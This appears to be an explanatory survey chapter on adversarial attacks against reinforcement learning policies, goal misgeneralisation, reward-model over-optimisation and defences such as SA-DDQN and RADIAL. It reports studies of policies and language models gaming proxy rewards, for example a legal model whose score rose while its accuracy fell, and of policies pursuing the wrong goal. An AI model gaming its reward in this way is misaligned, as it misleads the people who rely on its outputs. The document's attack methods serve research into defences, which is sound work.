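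Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. Each policy saw the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, for a total of 28,224 input values between 0 and 1. They used the fast gradient sign method at every step. This method needs a correct answer to move away from, so they treated the policy's highest-rated action as correct, which is reasonable if the policy plays well.

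In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered screen as an ordinary picture would erase the change. The attacker would have to alter the numbers that reach the network rather than the picture on the screen.

Slightly larger changes can survive that rounding. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used ten steps of PGD to change each pixel by at most 1/255, which is one intensity level in an 8-bit image. Their policy's average score in Pong fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst possible. In Freeway the score fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from about 1,308 to 56.

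Huang and colleagues also tried attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. In one Pong example, the most damaging such change drew a false ball below the real one. The policy moved the paddle to the wrong place and lost the point. This failure is less puzzling than those caused by faint attacks, since a second ball might mislead a person too.

Attacks computed on one policy also lowered the return of another policy that had learned the same game from different random starting weights. They usually did less damage if the second policy was trained with a different algorithm, but the drop was still significant in most games. Attacks that changed only a few pixels lost little strength in most cases.

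Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that attacking every frame is wasteful and easier to detect. In Pong, a wrong move does nothing while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. To find the critical moments, they measured how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

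c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s).

Lin and colleagues attacked only when c, the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions, passed a chosen threshold. For example, c is 0.88 if the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, and near zero if all actions have similar probabilities. When c was high enough, they altered the frame to make the policy take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an early study of a Pong policy, used the policy's estimate of future reward instead of c to guide its attack.

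The score c measures the policy's confidence, not how much its choice of action affects the outcome. A policy that doesn't recognise a dangerous situation may have no strong preference between actions there, so this attacker would miss the opportunity to attack.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer policies to a chosen state. They trained a network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, sampled 2,000 sequences, and repeatedly refined the 400 that ended closest to the target. They then altered the current frame so that the policy would take the first planned action, and planned again from the resulting state. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

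### The attacker's own learning problem

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave these attacks a common mathematical form called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning, has a rule p(s′|s, a) for the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. The new version adds a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show the policy in state s. For an image, B(s) might contain every picture within 1/255 of the real one.

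At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation ν(s) from the set B(s). The policy picks an action based on ν(s), but the action takes effect in the true state s. Similarly, if a car's satellite navigation is wrong by two metres, a driver relying on it steers as if the car were two metres from its real position.

For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected return that an attacker can force satisfies

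V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The attacker picks the false observation ŝ that minimises the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of what follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the same kind of equation but maximises over actions. Finding the best attack is therefore itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the policy under attack is part of the environment.

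An attacker who looks only one step ahead can miss the most damaging attack. Suppose one false observation makes the policy lose 2 points immediately and has no later effect. Another causes no immediate loss but leads to a state where the next attack makes the policy lose 10 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second observation is worth 9 points to the attacker, compared with 2 for the first.

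Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. A neural network took the true state and output a change. The program clipped this change to the budget and gave the altered state to the policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network to lower the policy's reward. The target policies controlled simulated walking or running bodies, using sensor readings instead of images. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

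| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Lowest-value action | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The attack that changes the action as much as possible doesn't account for consequences. The "lowest-value" attack uses an estimate of each action's long-term value, but the estimate assumes that the policy's later observations will be correct. The learned attack accounts for its own future changes to the observations, and it did the most damage in all four tasks. The Ant and HalfCheetah bodies stopped making progress under the lowest-value attack, while the learned attack made them move in the opposite direction.

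Testing only against random noise would have made the Ant policy look dependable, because it lost less than 8% of its reward. As with classifiers, even the learned attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for the attack and reported the most damaging result.

Their 2020 paper also proves a limit on the damage. The loss in expected return from the worst attack is at most

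2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring sign, and D is the largest difference that a permitted change can make to the policy's action probabilities. D runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 · R_max · D. But returns can only range from −100 · R_max to 100 · R_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, D is 1 as soon as a permitted change alters its choice in any state. The bound gives a good reason to want stable actions, but it guarantees very little for most policies.

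### Fragile policies without a neural network

In one of the 2021 examples, an agent has to walk across a small grid towards a target while avoiding traps. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best policy from a table that stored a value for every cell, without using a neural network. An attacker who could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap.

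This policy fails because the observation no longer identifies the state, even though the policy itself has no fragile patterns, overlapping internal concepts or approximation errors. If the agent could be in either of two cells that require different moves, no fixed rule that picks an action from a single observation can be right in both. A classifier would fail in the same way if the attacker's permitted changes could turn an image of one class into an image of another.

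An agent can recover some of the missing information by remembering what it saw and did earlier. In the grid, a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect. Choosing actions partly at random can also help. In a three-state example from 2020, an attacker who misreports the states reduces the reward of the policy that is best without an attack to zero, but a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, against the most damaging attacker, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

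The Pong results need a different explanation, because a change of 1/255 per pixel doesn't hide the ball or anything else the policy needs to see to play well. Zhang and colleagues think the neural network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari games. The causes discussed for image classifiers are therefore plausible for these policies too. A robot with noisy position sensors may both have a vulnerable network and lack information it needs.

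### One direction for a whole episode

If fragile patterns are responsible, one fixed change might work in many different situations, because it would reverse the same pattern each time. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games. ("MDPs" are Markov decision processes, here the different games.)

The study defines a high-sensitivity direction by its effect on the total reward R. A direction v qualifies if, for some size ε, adding εv to every observation lowers the expected reward sharply,

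E[R with observations s + εv] ≪ E[R with observations s],

while adding a random change r of the same length leaves it nearly unchanged,

E[R with observations s + εr] ≈ E[R with observations s].

The definition uses reward because changing the action may do no harm. Comparing the change with one in a random direction excludes changes that do damage only because they are large.

Korkmaz proved that such directions exist for a simple linear policy. This policy assigns a list of weights w_a to each action a and, given an observation s, takes the action with the highest score w_a·s. Suppose action b earns nothing in many of the states that normally bring in the reward. If the weight lists don't overlap too much, adding a multiple of w_b to the observation raises b's score more than any other. A modest change is then enough to make the policy choose b in all these states. A random change of the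 same length barely affects the scores, because with 28,224 inputs, typically only about 1/168 of its length points along w_b. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small effects adding up, applied to actions.

For the experiments, Korkmaz took a single state and computed a small change that makes the policy switch to another action. One method, elastic-net regularisation, penalises both the squared length of the change and the sum of its absolute values, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The other, from Carlini and Wagner, penalises only the squared length. Korkmaz then rescaled the change to a fixed L2 length κ, small enough for random noise of that length to have little effect, and added it to observations in several settings:

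- In the individual setting, the attacker computes a new direction in every state.
- In the episode-independent setting, the attacker computes one direction in a random state of one episode and adds it to every observation in another episode.
- In the environment-independent setting, the direction comes from a different game.
- In the algorithm-independent setting, the direction comes from a policy trained with a different algorithm, in the same game or another.

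A normalised score makes the games comparable:

impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − worst score).

The worst score is what the policy gets if it takes the worst action in every state. If a Pong policy scores 21 normally and −21 at worst, an attack that lowers its score to 0 has an impact of 0.5. The table gives the impact, averaged over ten episodes, of adding a single direction throughout an episode.

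| Game | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini–Wagner | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
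| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

When the elastic-net attack was applied within a single game, one unchanging pattern did as much damage in Pong as choosing the worst action in every state. In BankHeist, the impact was about ten times that of noise of the same magnitude. An attacker could compute such a pattern once, in advance, and use it without observing the game again.

In JamesBond, one fixed direction had an impact of 0.612, while new elastic-net directions computed in every state had only 0.098. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The individually computed changes pushed it towards a different action each time. In CrazyClimber, the constant push left the character stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. A repeated mistake can therefore do more harm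 than a series of unrelated ones, even if each unrelated change suits its own frame better.

### Do different games share fragile patterns?

Korkmaz concluded that these directions correspond to non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, and that different games share these features. Part of the evidence is that a direction often pushes many states towards the same action. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of changed decisions switched to one action. In RoadRunner, 27.9% switched to the two actions that move the character directly left, compared with about 11% if the changes had been spread evenly over the game's 18 actions. The pattern was weaker in TimePilot, where the most common action received 18.5%.

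How well a direction computed in one game works in another depends heavily on the attacker's method. Elastic-net directions from another game had far more impact than noise in five of the six games, and probably in TimePilot as well. Carlini–Wagner directions were very effective in RoadRunner and Pong and moderately effective in JamesBond, but had less impact than noise in BankHeist, TimePilot and CrazyClimber. If these games shared high-sensitivity directions in general, both methods should have found them more consistently.

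A possible reason is that elastic-net concentrates the change on fewer pixels. At the same overall length, each one changes more, and the policy may react to them as it would to a small object on the screen. Huang and colleagues also found that changes to a few pixels transferred well between policies trained with different algorithms. The directions that transfer may therefore resemble the false ball in Pong more than a faint texture. Korkmaz's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

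Ten episodes are enough to establish the largest effects but not the smaller ones. In BankHeist, elastic-net directions from another game had an impact of 0.496 ± 0.055 (standard error), compared with 0.078 ± 0.037 for noise. The difference is about six times its own standard error. In TimePilot, the impacts were 0.312 ± 0.118 and 0.031 ± 0.063, a difference of only about two standard errors. These errors measure variation between episodes, not between separately trained policies.

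Showing that a policy is sensitive to a direction isn't enough to show that the direction is a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues provided the further evidence for photographs with their relabelling experiments. Korkmaz didn't run the equivalent test, which would train a new policy on altered frames and check whether it could play the real game. Without that test, the directions could be weaknesses like those Nakkiran exploited, which match no pattern in the data.

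Transfer between games suggests a common cause, which may lie in the policies' design rather than in the games. The policies in the main comparison used closely related networks and the same training algorithm, which could make them sensitive to similar patterns. In Pong, directions from another game had an impact above 0.96 on four variants of the design, but all four used the same type of network. Testing a very different design would give better evidence of whether the games or the networks are responsible.

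Korkmaz also applied directions from ordinary policies to policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' method for resisting attacks. Directions from the same game had an impact of 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. Directions from another game had impacts of 0.546, 0.241 and 0.659 in the same three games. The impact of random noise never exceeded 0.061. Korkmaz chose the length of the change based on the effect of random noise of that length, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited the change to 1/255 per pixel. The result shows that protection against one kind of change may not extend to another, but it doesn't show that the training failed within the limit it was designed for.

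The 2022 paper also claimed that ordinary and adversarially trained policies share exactly the same high-sensitivity directions, but later work by the same researcher suggests otherwise. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) computed the gradient in every state that a policy visited and extracted the single direction that best summarised them all. In adversarially trained policies, this main direction concentrated on different parts of the screen than in ordinary policies. Both findings can be true if a policy has many sensitive directions, since adversarial training may move the main one while large enough changes along some of the old ones still do damage. In that case, the directions aren't exactly the same, and the 2022 claim was too strong.

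The 2024 paper also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a policy's sensitivity in one set of episodes lies along the main direction found in a second set. When both sets were normal episodes, the score was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist and 0.77 in RoadRunner, but only 0.49 in Pong. When the second set came from episodes under a Carlini–Wagner attack, the score fell to 0.28 in BankHeist and 0.04 in Pong. Korkmaz took this to mean that attacks bring out different fragile features. Some of the drop may simply occur because a policy that keeps making mistakes ends up in different states.

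### What the attacker needs to know

These attacks require different kinds of access. For PGD, the attacker needs the policy's weights and control over the numbers it receives as input at every step. An attacker who uses a substitute policy doesn't need the weights, but does need a copy of the training environment or something close to it. The learned attack of Zhang and colleagues requires no weights or gradients, but the attacker has to run the policy many times, see the true state and know the reward. These conditions are easy to meet in a simulator but much harder to meet with a physical machine that belongs to someone else.

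A fixed direction requires the least work during the attack, because once the attacker has computed it, they would only need to add a constant pattern to the camera signal. Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker might get a similar effect by painting marks on a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. Such marks would have to work from many distances and angles, which is harder than adding the same numbers to every frame of a game.

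Some newer robot policies build on vision-language models. They take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, so an attacker could alter either input. If the weights are public, an attacker can compute gradients for both inputs. Otherwise, a related public model might serve as a substitute. The experiments on Atari games and simulated bodies used much smaller networks, each trained for a single task, so their attack success rates can't be assumed to hold for these robots. Errors still compound, because a robot that misjudges one movement must plan the next from the wrong position.

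## Do learned policies fail when nobody attacks them?

Learned policies often fail without an attacker, because many rules earn a high return in training and some of them work only there. A policy may have memorised its training levels, or it may rely on an on-screen detail that happened to track progress. It may also navigate competently to the wrong place. When a trained network supplies the reward, training the policy can push it towards behaviour that the network scores too highly.

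### Memorising levels

If a game plays out identically every time, a policy can ignore the screen, repeat one successful sequence of button presses and score as well as a policy that reacts to what happens. The original Atari test suite had this weakness. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, describes a common countermeasure called sticky actions. With a fixed probability, the game repeats the policy's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence soon fails.

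*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested sticky actions and random starting positions in randomly generated grid mazes. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), policies had a high capacity to memorise particular mazes, and these measures often failed to prevent it. Neither measure changes the maze itself, so a policy can still learn a route from every cell.

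Cobbe and colleagues measured memorisation with CoinRun, a simple game with randomly generated levels. The character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained policies on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Training lasted 256 million steps, so a policy trained on only 100 levels played each one thousands of times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a basic three-layer network and a deeper one.

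| Training levels | Basic network, seen levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, seen levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network did no better with 100 levels, but it needed far fewer levels to close the gap between training and new levels. Mazes required more variety in training. Policies that observed only the cells around them still had a gap of 24 percentage points after training on 1,000 mazes, and needed about 64,000 to bring it below one point.

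*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, called Procgen. Policies needed to train on up to 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, policies played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the scores showed that the policies had learned almost nothing general. Atari policies like those that Huang and Korkmaz attacked learn in a similar setting, so their high normal scores don't show how well they would cope with anything new.

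### Details that track progress

A policy can also fail on new levels because it relies on the wrong part of the screen. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. The timer advances as the character does, and the background scrolls backwards, so both indicate progress. A policy given only the scoreboard as input still reached the target training score of 5,000.

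When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the timer probably did some harm. The scores were still far below 5,000, so the policies had probably picked up other misleading cues too, although the comparison with 5,000 is difficult because test episodes began at different points in the levels.

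Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and describe what the policy sees as

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

Here s is the true state of the game. The function f produces the features that depend on s in the same way in every level, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the features that also depend on the level θ, such as the positions of the clouds, and h combines both sets of features into one image.

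A small example shows why training can produce a policy that uses both a reliable input and an unreliable one. Suppose the correct action is a number s, and the policy observes two numbers. The first is always s. The second is s in level A and −s in level B. A policy that outputs w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second is perfect in level A whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Trained only on level A, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), the solution with the smallest norm, and this policy always outputs zero in level B. Training on both levels adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only solution.

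Song and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear control problem, gradient descent can't remove the level-specific part. In simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding layers to the linear policy or making them wider narrowed the gap, even though neither change let the policy represent anything new.

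### Running past the coin

Training on more levels doesn't help if the misleading cue holds in all of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times the most that any Procgen game needed. As usual in CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers tested the policies on levels with the coin in a random place, the policies still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

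The policies had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Even without randomisation, the coin had some influence on the policies, which missed it slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

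The same thing happened in mazes, where policies that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues also trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the gem is the wrong choice only if the designer wanted lines. The policy's choice depends on the network's biases as well as on the data, as do image classifiers' preferences for texture or shape.

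A cue can mislead a policy even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly during training. In one game, keys open chests, and only opened chests earn reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

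The training algorithm in these experiments uses two networks that share most of their layers. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values to positions beside the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. Even a critic that had correctly learned to value the coin might therefore not have produced a policy that collects it.

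### Lost skill and wrong goals

A policy that gets stuck or runs into an obstacle has lost its skill. A policy that skilfully runs past the coin has kept its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a policy's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = average over possible goals of the probability that a policy pursuing that goal would take τ,

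p_device(τ) = average over simple rules without a goal of the probability that the rule would produce τ.

They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the policy earns little reward and p_agent is larger than p_device. They checked this definition on paths through a 20 by 20 grid, generated by fixed rules instead of trained policies. A path to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while a mostly random path had about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly needs too much computation in larger environments. The claim that the CoinRun policy's goal was to move right is based on observing its behaviour.

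A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach much worse states than the accidents an incompetent policy causes. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead with a learned model of the world and a learned reward. A better model of the world would make the policy more competent in new situations, but if the learned reward is biased, better planning would also make the policy pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

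### When a network supplies the reward

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the policies learned the wrong behaviour from it. For most of what language models write, no simple program can calculate a correct reward. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a network called a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model, which is the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy's outputs are the reward model's inputs, so this training searches for inputs that score highly, including those that score higher than they should.

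*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. Three possible answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model partly rewards an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has in abundance, and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Developers usually add a penalty λ for moving away from the initial policy π₀. Training then leads to a policy that gives answer z a probability proportional to

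π₀(z) · exp(score(z)/λ).

Suppose the initial policy produces the third answer 1% of the time and the other two equally often. The averages then change as follows.

| | Share of third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| λ = 0.05 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| λ = 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so moderate training improves quality. With a very weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the rare answer that the reward model overrates.

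*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its preference labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

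To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π produces. With d as its square root, the gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants estimated from the results. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the curve is regular, at least in their setting.

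Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, though the study compared only these two sizes.

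The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judges. It may share errors with the proxies, and the experiment can't detect cases where people prefer an answer that merely looks good.

### Does over-optimisation persist?

Over-optimisation has persisted in newer methods, though the curve doesn't always have the same shape. Some train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

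*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from rubrics, written lists of grading criteria. On a separate medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

A language model trained on legal questions got worse much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. That comparison used only 84 questions, but the evidence from after training is much stronger. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become longer, with more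 citations and legal jargon.

An imperfect reward doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates most.

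More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true reward that grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Once K is larger than about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

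They tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish as M grows. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used no human judges.

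Developers can also collect new preferences during training and update the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which this slowed over-optimisation, but each update brought a smaller improvement.

### What these failures share with adversarial examples

These failures and many adversarial examples occur because the network relies on something that predicted the label or the reward only under training conditions. The timer in Sonic is like the fragile textures that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. But an attacker has to search for a change that reverses a texture, while an ordinary new level is enough to make the timer misleading.

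In CoinRun, the policy ignores a change that it should respond to, since the coin has visibly moved and the correct route has changed with it. Adversarial examples cause the opposite mistake, in which a classifier responds to a change that it should ignore. Making a policy less sensitive to small changes in its observations therefore wouldn't teach it to follow the coin.

Failures are easier to measure without a worst-case search. Testing a policy on a random sample of new levels gives a fair estimate of its average performance, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. But the sample has to include the situations the policy will meet in use. New CoinRun levels with the coin still on the right would not have revealed that the policy had learned the wrong goal.

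Random variation in training also helps more against these failures than against attacks. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. A randomly placed coin usually breaks the link between moving right and earning the reward. In contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise gave classifiers almost no protection against attacks.

Over-optimisation of a reward model is closer to an adversarial attack, because it involves a search for inputs that a network misjudges. The search usually happens during training, and best-of-n sampling repeats it for each question the deployed model answers. Both are searches for answers that the reward model overrates, rather than for observations that mislead the policy. The answers also do not have to stay close to a particular original, because the penalty only limits how far the policy's probabilities move overall. A single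 answer can therefore be completely different from anything the policy would normally have written.

An attacker can also search among ordinary changes to the environment. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, did this in Overcooked, a cooking game, by placing a few extra onions or dishes in the kitchen before play began. They used gradients to estimate which placements would most disturb the policy's usual actions, and the chosen placements greatly reduced its reward. The policies mostly failed by losing skill, and less often by pursuing the wrong goal. These arrangements could all arise in normal play, so a policy might encounter one without an attacker.

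## Does training a policy against attacks make it dependable?

Training against attacks makes a policy much harder to mislead with the kind of change used in training. It gives little assurance about other changes, and it often lowers the policy's return when nobody attacks. Some defences try to keep the policy's action the same under every permitted change to its observations, while others train the policy against a second network that learns to attack it.

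### Keeping the chosen action the same

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence for Atari policies called SA-DDQN. It starts from a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of every action and picks the highest. Suppose the network prefers action a* when it sees the true state s. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, gives the penalty that SA-DDQN adds to the usual training loss as

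R = max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where B(s) is again the set of false observations the attacker may show. The inner part looks for the observation at which another action overtakes a* by the most, or comes closest to doing so.

Suppose the network values "left" at 5.0 and "right" at 4.6, but some permitted observation changes these to 4.7 and 4.9. R is then 0.2, and training pushes the value of "left" back above that of "right". Once "left" leads by at least c at every permitted observation, R stays at −c and the penalty has no further effect.

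PGD searches for the worst observation but may miss it. Interval bound propagation avoids the search by calculating a range that must contain every possible output. It starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for each input value. A first-layer neuron can then differ from its normal value by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. The ReLU replaces any negative end of the range with zero, and the next layer takes the resulting ranges as input. At the last layer, every action has a lower bound L(a) and an upper bound U(a) on its value.

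These bounds are safe but can be much too wide. If two neurons both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But the interval calculation treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Such errors build up over many layers.

RADIAL, a 2021 method by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains the network to keep these ranges apart. For a better action a and a worse action b, with a gap of g = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), the penalty is

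g · max(0, U(b) − L(a) + g/2).

Korkmaz prints the gap with the opposite sign, but then the penalty would push down the value of the better action. Suppose "left" is worth 5 and "right" 4, and within the budget "left" could fall to 4.3 and "right" could rise to 4.6. The penalty is (5 − 4) × (4.6 − 4.3 + 0.5) = 0.8. If the actions were worth 5.00 and 4.99, the penalty would be close to zero because confusing them loses almost no value. SA-DDQN doesn't weight mistakes by the gap between the actions' values.

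A walking robot's policy outputs a probability distribution over continuous movements, so there is no short list of actions to compare. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes how both ideas carry over to such policies. Zhang and colleagues' regulariser penalises the largest shift in the distribution that a permitted change can cause. RADIAL assumes that the attacker makes movements that worked well as unlikely as the bounds allow, and those that worked badly as likely.

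### What a certificate guarantees

The same bounds can provide a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. If L(a*) is higher than U(b) for every other action b, no permitted change can alter the policy's choice at that observation. If this holds at every step of an episode, the policy gets the same return as it would without an attack.

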